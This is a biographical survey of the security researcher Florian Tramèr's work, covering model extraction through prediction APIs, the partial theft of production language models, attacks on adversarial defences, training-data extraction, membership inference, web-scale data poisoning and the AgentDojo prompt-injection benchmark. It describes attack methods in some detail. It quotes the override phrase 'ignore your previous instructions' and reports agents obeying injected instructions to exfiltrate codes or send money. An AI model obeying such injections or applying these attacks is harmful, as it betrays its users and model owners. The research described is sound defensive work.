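# Florian Tramèr: career, research and public views, from EPFL and Stanford to ETH Zurich's SPY Lab

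## Studies at EPFL and the first work on stealing models

Florian Tramèr is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, where he leads the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. The lab designs attacks that test how machine-learning systems perform in the worst case, to make them safer. According to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Florian Tramer*, he currently studies the worst-case behaviour of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

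### Models, interfaces and worst cases

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction. It computes the prediction using a set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of examples. A very simple model can have three parameters, while a large language model has billions. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model, copy it or examine how it works.

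Companies that have paid to train a model therefore tend to keep its parameters on their own servers and sell access through a query interface, or API. The customer sends an input, gets back a prediction and pays a small fee. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), secrecy also matters legally because current law protects models as trade secrets, which leaves the owner of a leaked model with no legal means of protecting it.

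Security researchers judge such systems differently from most engineers. A classifier that gets 99.9% of ordinary photographs right is reliable enough for sorting holiday pictures, but its average accuracy is little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker, who doesn't pick photographs at random. An attacker can build an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, and submit it as often as they like. In the standard example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes the model label it a gibbon. The same reasoning applies to secrecy, which has to hold against the customer trying hardest to learn something.

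### EPFL, 2009 to 2016

Tramèr's CV lists a bachelor's degree from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, from 2009 to 2012. He spent his final year on exchange at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. For his master's degree, from 2013 to 2015, he wrote a thesis titled *Algorithmic Fairness Revisited* under Jean-Pierre Hubaux, and over the same two years he worked as a research assistant to the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay. He graduated with the highest master's grades at EPFL, and the school's president gave him first prize for this at the graduation ceremony, which EPFL's *Magistrale 2015 gloriously eclectic* (2015) describes. He then stayed for a year as a scientific assistant with Hubaux.

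The work with Vaudenay was pure cryptography. Its main subject was "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations in those numbers, each slightly off. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations without the errors, but the errors make the problem so hard that cryptographers build encryption on it. They need to know the best available algorithms for solving it to choose safe key sizes. Tramèr, Vaudenay and Alexandre Duc published improved algorithms at the Eurocrypt conference in 2015.

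He then worked with Hubaux on protecting genetic data. Genome-wide association studies compare the genomes of people with and without a disease, and the published statistics can reveal who took part. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's output, protects the participants, but the noise it requires makes the medical results less accurate. In a 2015 paper, Tramèr, Hubaux and two colleagues sought a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy by assuming that the attacker starts with only limited knowledge of who is in the study.

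The thesis work became FairTest, a tool for finding unfair treatment in software that makes decisions from personal data. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) treats such unfairness as a kind of bug. It defines an "association bug" as a strong statistical link between a program's outputs and membership of a protected group, in some meaningful subset of users, with no factor that explains it. In one example, the office retailer Staples often offered discounts to online customers living within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. Low-income customers tended to live further away, so they paid more, although the program never used anyone's income.

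An effect seen across a whole population can vanish or even reverse in subgroups. In 1973, Berkeley's overall admission rates seemed to disfavour women, while individual departments showed no bias or the opposite one. FairTest therefore splits users repeatedly by age, location or other attributes in the data, each time choosing the split that makes the association strongest. This requires up to eight times fewer candidate groups than earlier unguided searches. In a model that predicted hospital visits from past insurance claims, FairTest found high overall accuracy but errors concentrated among elderly patients, especially those with certain existing conditions. An insurer that used the model to set premiums could have unintentionally discriminated against them.

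Tramèr and colleagues built the tool to help honest developers find their own mistakes, and did not address applications built to hide their bias. His next project focused on a hostile party.

### Solving for the parameters

The new project was about model extraction, which means recovering a model's hidden parameters, or a working copy of it, by sending it queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a paying customer could cheaply work out the parameters of several popular kinds of model from their answers alone. Tramèr's coauthors were Fan Zhang at Cornell University, Ari Juels (who had also worked on FairTest) and Thomas Ristenpart at Cornell Tech, and Michael Reiter at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

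A thief might want to stop paying for queries, or to test messages in private against a copied spam filter until one gets through. A thief might also want the information that a copied model can leak about the people in its training data.

The attack relies on a convenience. The commercial services of the time returned a label ("fraud" or "not fraud") together with a confidence value, a probability given to many decimal places. Logistic regression, one of the most widely used models for yes-or-no questions, computes that probability in two steps. It multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds a constant, giving w·x + b, and then squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

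p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Anyone who sees p can undo the squeezing:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left side is now a known number, and so is x, because the attacker chose it. Each query therefore gives one exact linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

A lender's model might have two features and three secret numbers, w₁, w₂ and b. The attacker first sends (0, 0) and gets back p = 0.2. The odds are 0.2/0.8, whose natural logarithm is −1.386, and since both features are zero, that is b. Next, (1, 0) returns 0.5. The log-odds are 0, so w₁ + b = 0 and w₁ = 1.386. Finally, (0, 1) returns 0.1, with log-odds of −2.197, so w₂ = −0.811. The attacker now has a copy of the model. For a new applicant with features (2, 1), the copy gives 2 × 1.386 − 0.811 − 1.386 = 0.575, which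 is a probability of 0.64, the same as the original would return. Any three queries would work unless they lie on one line, in which case one of them would add no new information.

In local tests on public data sets, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tried. Stealing a model trained on a million records cost no more than stealing one trained on a hundred, provided both had the same number of features.

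Other models took more work. A small neural network gives equations that can't be solved directly, so Tramèr and colleagues fitted a copy by repeated adjustment, much as in ordinary training. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no splits, have no equations to solve. Their confidence values identified the branch where an input ended up, so an attacker could find every split by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the value changed.

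The team also ran the attacks online against Amazon and BigML, a smaller company whose customers could charge others for using their models. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model that recognized handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying one that predicted income took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents. It needed more queries because Amazon first sorted numerical inputs into bins, whose edges the attacker had to find. Copying a credit-risk tree on BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies. All the copies matched their originals on every input tested.

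For some models, stealing the parameters also exposed private training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, stores some of its training examples in the model, and the attack recovered recognisable handwritten digits. With a face-recognition model, the researchers first stole an approximate copy and then used it to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training set. This took about 41,000 queries, compared with about 800,000 for reconstructing the faces directly through the interface.

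### What withholding the confidence values achieved

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label. This made the attack harder but did not prevent it. An attacker can still look for points where the label flips, since these trace the model's boundary between two classes. For two-class models, an older method by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek did this with about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as the equation-solving attack. Another method, which retrains the copy in rounds and each time queries the inputs where the copy is least certain, reached 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries. Models with several classes needed around 26,000 queries.

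Neural networks were the hardest to copy. After an average of 108,200 queries that returned only labels, the copies matched the originals on 98 to 99% of inputs. The researchers doubted that an attack on that scale would save money.

Rounding the confidence values was a weaker defense. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, and the equation-solving attack worked as well as before at four or five places. At two or three, it weakened but still beat the label-only attacks by a wide margin. Rounding to three or four places seriously weakened the attack on many classification trees. Differential privacy in its usual form doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects the training records and not the parameters. For example, a model with every weight set to zero is perfectly private, but an attacker can extract it immediately.

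The researchers notified the affected services in February 2016 and presented the paper that August at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference. WIRED covered it, as EPFL's *IC Alumnus Florian Tramèr in WIRED* (2016) noted, and a Quartz headline called the theft a high-school-level exercise. That is about right for the algebra used on logistic regression, but the paper's contribution was to show that the algebra worked on the interface of every commercial service the team examined.

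### One layer of ChatGPT

Tramèr left that autumn for a doctorate in Dan Boneh's group at Stanford. Over the following years, other researchers extended exact extraction to somewhat deeper neural networks, but these were small and of a particular type, and the attacker had to be able to feed in arbitrary numbers and read very precise outputs. Language models are vastly larger and take words as input. Most people in the field had dismissed precise theft of a commercial model as impractical.

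In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of such a model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, is Tramèr's most frequent collaborator. Daniel Paleka is a doctoral student in Tramèr's group, and Tramèr is the paper's last author. Their attack started at the network's output, whereas earlier attacks had started at the input and worked forward.

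A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of that list, at most a few thousand in the models that the team attacked, is the model's hidden width, h. The final layer is a table of weights, W, that converts the h numbers into the full set of scores.

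The stretching can be detected from the model's outputs. For example, a model might have a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, where the first score equals the first hidden number, the second score equals the second, and the third is their sum. Each output is then a point in three-dimensional space, and all the outputs lie on one plane because the third score always equals the first plus the second. Someone who collects outputs will soon notice that each new one is a combination of two earlier ones, and can conclude that the hidden width is two.

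The real attack does this with thousands of dimensions. The attacker sends more than h random prompts, stacks the resulting lists of scores and counts how many independent directions they contain. Rounding errors distort the count, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique that ranks the directions by size. The sizes drop sharply after the last real direction. The method was right to within one on five of six open models with known widths. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and a closer look showed that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

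The same calculation yields the final layer itself, up to an unknown h-by-h transformation. Outputs alone can't fully determine that transformation, because scrambling the hidden numbers and rewriting W to undo the scrambling would leave the outputs unchanged.

No provider displayed the raw scores, but OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score to steer the text. The attacker boosts four unlikely tokens until they join the token that is normally most likely in the top five, then subtracts the known boost from their log-probabilities. Comparing the results with the top token's log-probability shows how far each of the four scores lies from the top token's score. Repeating this through the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, recovers the whole list.

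OpenAI gave permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

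The team gave estimates where it chose not to extract the layer, to keep the weights secure. At OpenAI's request, it also left the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models out of the paper, and it deleted the data afterwards.

A companion blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the idea to 2020. Its inventors saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the providers that December and waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine the bias feature with log-probabilities, which makes the attack roughly ten times more expensive but still possible. Even without seeing any probabilities, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out its score from the bias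 required. Anthropic had never offered the bias feature, so its models were not vulnerable.

The attack left nearly all of each model secret because it depends on the last step being purely linear. A single non-linear step, of which a language model has many, stops it from reaching the layer below. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this, and no immediate practical harm in knowing the one layer. The attack recovers that layer only in scrambled form, but they saw a possible way to find its exact weights. Providers usually store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and only one way of unscrambling the layer should produce weights that fit this rounding. Finding it is very hard in general, and the problem is closely related to those that cryptographers base encryption on, such as learning with errors. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a theoretical paper, studies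 how to steal whole models from a simpler class, which includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

The 2024 paper won one of ten best paper awards at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). USENIX gives its Test of Time Awards only to work of lasting impact that is at least ten years old, and the 2016 paper received one in August 2026, the first year it qualified. In the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026), Ristenpart describes hardening query interfaces against this kind of theft as an ongoing challenge.

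## Stanford and Google Brain: attacks, defences and privacy

Tramèr moved to Stanford in 2016 and finished his doctorate there in 2021 with a thesis titled *Measuring and Enhancing the Security of Machine Learning*. Schmidt Sciences, which later funded him, names the cryptographer Dan Boneh as his supervisor in its online biography, *Florian Tramèr*. The Swiss National Science Foundation supported Tramèr with a fellowship from 2018 to 2020. In 2018 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for his and Boneh's research. It said it considered Tramèr a very strong student and expected excellent work on machine-learning security to be very important for AI safety.

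Tramèr's CV lists two summer internships, at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights in 2017 and at Google in Mountain View in 2018. From 2020 to 2021 he consulted for Chainlink, a company that feeds outside data to blockchains, under Ari Juels, his co-author on the model-stealing paper. He then spent a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain in Zurich, hosted by Andreas Terzis, and joined ETH in 2022. Some of his Stanford work had little to do with machine learning, such as the attacks on anonymous cryptocurrency transactions he published with Boneh and Kenneth Paterson.

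### Ensemble adversarial training

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient. For a given photograph, calculus gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the model's loss, the measure of its error, rises fastest. The cheapest attack computes this direction once and moves every pixel by a fixed small amount ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates such images throughout training, labels them correctly and trains the model on them as well. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues at Google had trained the classifier Inception v3 this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it resisted one-step attacks well. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, showed that much of this resistance was illusory. Its co-authors included Boneh and Nicolas Papernot,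 then at Pennsylvania State University, who has worked with Tramèr regularly since.

The training can fail because the attack images come from the gradients of the model being trained. The loss on those images can fall because the model learns to classify everything near each photograph correctly, or because the loss becomes so jagged around the photograph that the gradient points in a useless direction. In the second case, which researchers call gradient masking, the attack produces harmless images that the model classifies correctly, while harmful ones still exist a short distance away.

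The one-step attack caused a 69.6% error rate on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 26.6% on the defended one. When Tramèr and colleagues made the images on a different, undefended model and used them against the defended model, its error rate rose to 36.3%. It rose to 64.8% when they first took a small random step, to get clear of the jagged region, and computed the gradient from there. An attack that followed the gradient twice reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

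Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its attack images from other models that are already trained and frozen. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so these images are reasonably strong, and training the new model cannot weaken them. On a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, the worst of 20 transferred attacks caused an error rate of 44.4% without any defence, 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 27.0% after the ensemble version. Errors on unaltered photographs rose by about half a percentage point. The model came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. The team then released it, and most final-round entries built on it.

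Ensemble adversarial training defended only against attackers who couldn't see the model. Tramèr and colleagues reported that with access to the parameters, the random-step attack and multi-step attacks worked about as well as before. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also noted that the random-step attack still got around the defence. Tramèr and colleagues' diagnosis of gradient masking has held up better than the defence they proposed. The competition also showed that average scores can hide weaknesses, since the overall winner scored 95.3% across all attacks but only 11.8% against the worst of them.

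### Thirteen defences, thirteen failures

Many defences of that period failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them. Researchers responded by asking for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Almost no paper proposing a defence included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had solved the problem. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from three leading machine-learning conferences, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of defences across the field would fail, but they made their selection before attacking and reported every result. They also contacted the team behind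 each defence. All but one replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

The original evaluations had usually included an attack described as adaptive, but often it was reused from an earlier defence without accounting for what the new one changed. Some evaluations maximised a quantity that could be high even when the model classified the image correctly, so even a perfect search would have failed. Others left part of the defence out of the attack, or relied on gradients that the defence had made useless. k-Winners Take All made gradients useless on purpose by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input made the output jump. An attacker can get around this with methods that use only the model's outputs.

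Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images. A good attack on these defences picks an ordinary photograph of something else and alters the input until one of the network's inner layers represents the two almost identically. A detector that relies on this representation then has little basis for rejecting the altered image.

None of this required new techniques, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That conclusion was based on the tools of 2020. By 2025 Tramèr and Carlini had published a benchmark for AI systems that try to break such defences on their own, and had repeated the 2020 exercise on defences for language models.

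Carlini co-authored 34 of the 68 conference papers that Tramèr's CV lists up to April 2026. Their first joint paper appeared in July 2020, and Carlini has co-authored 34 of the 56 papers since then. Boneh co-authored six of the 68, and Papernot and Terzis five each.

### Recovering GPT-2's training text

Around the same time, the two began working on what language models reveal about the text they were trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had memorised a good deal of its training text. The common view had been that a large model wouldn't memorise individual documents unless it overfitted, meaning that it did much better on its training text than on new text. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on new text, but an average over 40 gigabytes of text can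 hide a small number of memorised passages.

Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text or images that it memorised in training. The attack on GPT-2 had three steps.

1. Generate. The team had the model write 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third started from nothing, a third used extra randomness at the start for variety, and a third continued a few words taken from web pages.
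2. Rank. Memorised text should have low perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds each token on average. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 is certainty.
3. Check. The team searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then looked for the passages in the training data.

Ranking text by perplexity alone worked badly because it favoured repetitive passages, such as "I love you" over and over, which are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. So the team compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure was the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, so it scores low on both measures. A long random identifier barely compresses, so if GPT-2 predicts it easily, the model has probably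 memorised it. The team also compared GPT-2 with smaller versions of itself, which can memorise less text.

The team combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it. They checked 1,800 samples, 100 from each of the 18 combinations, and found 604 distinct memorised passages. In the best combination, web prompts ranked with zlib, 67% of the samples were memorised. Forty-six passages that weren't from news stories named individuals, and 16 gave private people's contact details. The team was able to extend one sample into 1,450 lines of source code. Some memorised strings appeared in only one training document, although usually many times within it.

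Larger models memorised more. The researchers found a document in which web links appeared different numbers of times. The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could reproduce every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times. The smallest version, with about a tenth as many parameters, reproduced none unless they gave it part of the link.

The count of 604 was a loose lower bound, since nobody had checked the other samples. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues automated the checking by using open models and a searchable index of their training data. From a billion tokens of output per model, they recovered between several hundred thousand and several million distinct 50-token passages. The version of ChatGPT they tested seemed to leak almost nothing until they found a prompt that made it drop its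 chatbot style. It then output more than ten thousand training examples for $200 worth of queries. The prompt worked only on that model. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

Later models have also leaked text, but in very different amounts. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In single runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT runs first needed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

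Output that matches the training data isn't always memorised, because a good model can also predict text it wasn't trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had an open model, OLMo 2, complete Wikipedia passages. It produced the correct next ten tokens about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it. Claims based on such short strings therefore overstate memorisation. This objection doesn't apply to the most striking GPT-2 examples, because no model can predict a random 128-bit identifier. For ordinary prose, Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers need to compare each result with similar text from outside the training data.

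### The likelihood-ratio test

Tramèr, Carlini and Terzis had by then used a similar comparison in a test for membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This matters most when membership itself is sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, a person's presence in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

Older membership inference attacks often used a single cut-off for all records. If the model's loss on a record was low, the record was probably in the training data. But any decent model does well on easy records, even ones it wasn't trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues instead used a likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which measures how surprising the model's behaviour is for each particular record.

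The attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target, half with the record and half without it. Each model assigns some confidence p to the record's correct label. The loss, −log p, doesn't follow a bell curve, so the attacker converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as in the model-stealing attack. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the log-odds from the models trained with the record and another to those from the models trained without it, and finds the height of each curve at the target model's log-odds. The ratio of the two heights is the evidence that the target was trained on the record.

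Suppose that for an unusual photograph the log-odds average 5 in models trained on it and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model gives the correct label 99% confidence, a log-odds of 4.6, which is 0.4 from the first average and 2.6 from the second. The ratio of the heights of the two normal curves at that point is e^((2.6² − 0.4²)/2), so the result is about 27 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. For an easy photograph, the averages might be 5 and 4.5, with the same standard deviation. The same 99% confidence then gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is no evidence of membership, yet a cut-off on the loss would treat the two photographs identically.

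The paper also changed how researchers score these attacks. Most earlier work reported average accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore fixed a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, and asked what share of members the attack still caught. They did this for older attacks as well, including one by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about outliers. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images:

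| Attack | Average accuracy | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Members caught at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Low false-positive rates matter because members are usually rare. If 1,000 people out of a million were in the training data, an attack with LiRA's results at a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 84 members and 999 non-members, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be non-members. At 0.001%, it would flag 22 members and only 10 non-members.

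LiRA takes a lot of computation, with 256 extra models used for most data sets in the main experiments. It also looks weaker against carefully trained targets. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, set the cut-offs without access to the target's own data and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. The attack caught fewer members, and its positive results became less reliable. It also tended to flag different records when they repeated the training with different random choices. These are fair objections to treating LiRA's published scores as the risk to a typical product. The test is still useful to a developer who wants to know how bad the leakage could get. Tramèr's group at ETH later built on it in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy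 Defenses are Misleading* (2024).

### What counts as private

Differential privacy limits all such attacks at once, including ones nobody has invented yet. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. "The attack flags this record" is one such outcome, so

share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

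With ε = 1, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate can identify at most 0.27% of members, compared with the 8.4% that LiRA identified without protection. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of nearly 300%, so it doesn't constrain an attack at that false-positive rate.

To get the guarantee, developers usually cap the influence of each record on every training step and add random noise. Tramèr and Boneh studied how much the noise reduces accuracy in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2021). A deep network normally learns its own features, which are the patterns, such as edges and textures, that it uses to make predictions. They found that on several standard image tasks, under moderate privacy limits, such a network did worse than a simple linear model using hand-designed features. Those features reveal nothing about the private data because they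 don't depend on it. A private network needed either far more private data or features learned from similar public data to do better than the linear model.

Using public data became the popular choice. Developers first train a large model on web text or images without privacy protection, then adapt it to the sensitive data with differential privacy. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2022), which Tramèr co-wrote, helped to show how well this works.

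He then questioned whether the resulting models should be called private. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, a position paper he wrote with Carlini and Gautam Kamath, won a best paper award at ICML in 2024, the same year as the paper on stealing part of ChatGPT. Its main objection is that "public" web data can still be private in the ordinary sense. The guarantee covers only the sensitive data added at the end, so a model can be called "differentially private" and still reproduce someone's address from a web page. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini warned that this could make people stop trusting the term.

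In an earlier example, one passage that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 contained a person's name, address and phone number, which had been online as contact details for a software project. Applying differential privacy to the web data itself isn't straightforward either. Protecting each web page separately doesn't protect a person whose details appear on several pages, and scraped text isn't labelled to show whose data it is.

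The position paper also argues that the reported accuracy may not carry over to the settings where privacy matters most. The images and text in the usual benchmarks resemble those on the web, but sensitive data such as medical records is mostly absent from the web. The approach also works best with the largest models, which are too big to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their data to the company that hosts the model. This could leave them with less privacy than before.

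## ETH Zurich: the SPY Lab, its work on AI agents and his present role

The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, appointed Tramèr tenure-track assistant professor of computer science in September 2021, while he was still finishing his doctorate, and he started the following year. Its *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2021) says the Board chose him because he would connect the department's research in IT security with its research in machine learning. It also mentions his work on visual ad blockers, programs that recognise advertisements by their appearance. That work influenced Adblock Plus, which has millions of users.

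### The lab

In January 2026, Tramèr's CV listed one postdoctoral researcher, Avital Shafran, and eight doctoral students: Michael Aerni, Edoardo Debenedetti, Lukas Fluri, Kristina Nikolić, Daniel Paleka, Pura Peetathawatchai, Javier Rando and Jie Zhang. Rando has joined Anthropic. Debenedetti is a research scientist at the AI Sequrity Company while he completes his doctorate. Tramèr teaches a course on privacy-enhancing technologies and co-teaches three others, on applied cryptography, large language models and practical information security.

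Much of the group's work looks for ways around protections that people already rely on. One paper listed by the SPY Lab found that artists can't reliably stop image generators from imitating their style by altering the images they post. Another shows that knowledge remains in a trained language model after "unlearning", a family of methods meant to remove it.

An early project with Google dealt with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data to make it misbehave. Hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned data could do, but they mostly assumed that the attacker could get it into the data set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could do this. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately.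 Some of the domains have expired by the time of the download, and anyone who buys one can choose which picture appears there. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a popular collection of about 400 million. In a local test, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

A second attack, which cost nothing, targeted the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use to train language models. Wikipedia takes these snapshots twice a month, working through the articles in a predictable order. A vandal who edits a page just before its turn gets the edit into the snapshot permanently, even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. The team found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. It recommended publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image so that downloaders can reject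 altered files, and six of the ten data sets in the study adopted this. However, this check also rejects images that their owners have only resized.

### AgentDojo

Unlike poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, prompt injection corrupts what the model reads while it is working. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or a browser, and it receives the user's request and the contents of the user's inbox as one stream of text. Nothing reliably marks an instruction inside an email as text to read rather than obey. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent may therefore be able to use its tools.

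Earlier tests of this weakness mostly gave a model a single piece of hostile text and looked at its next step. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced four simulated workplaces where an agent must choose its own tools and finish a job, which can take as many as 18 tool calls. Each workplace has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal.

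| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security tests | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
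| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

The hostile text appears only where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an incoming email or on a web page, and where the agent will encounter it during the task.

An agent that refused every request would be secure but useless, so the benchmark reports three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during an attack without harmful side effects, and the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met. Ordinary code calculates these by checking the state of the workplace afterwards, for example whether a payment went through. Some other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, which might be fooled by the same injection that fooled the agent.

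The main attack was a short note. It claimed to come from the user, addressed the model by name and asked it to do one other thing before the original task. These are the results for six of the ten models tested, with a margin of error of up to about four percentage points:

| Model | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
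| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. A model that can't complete most of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too, which may be why Command R+ looks safest. Capability doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3 Opus was nearly as good as GPT-4o at the users' tasks but achieved the attacker's goal about a quarter as often.

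The attack's success depended on the wording of the note. Three phrasings from earlier work, including "ignore your previous instructions", each succeeded against GPT-4o in less than 6% of tests. Using the right names for the user and the model raised the new attack's success rate by only about two percentage points, but one wrong name halved it. Success also depended on where the attacker could write. In the Slack workplace, where much of what the agent read came from web pages the attacker controlled, 92% of attacks on GPT-4o worked. The attacker never achieved one goal in the travel workplace, because it required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one.

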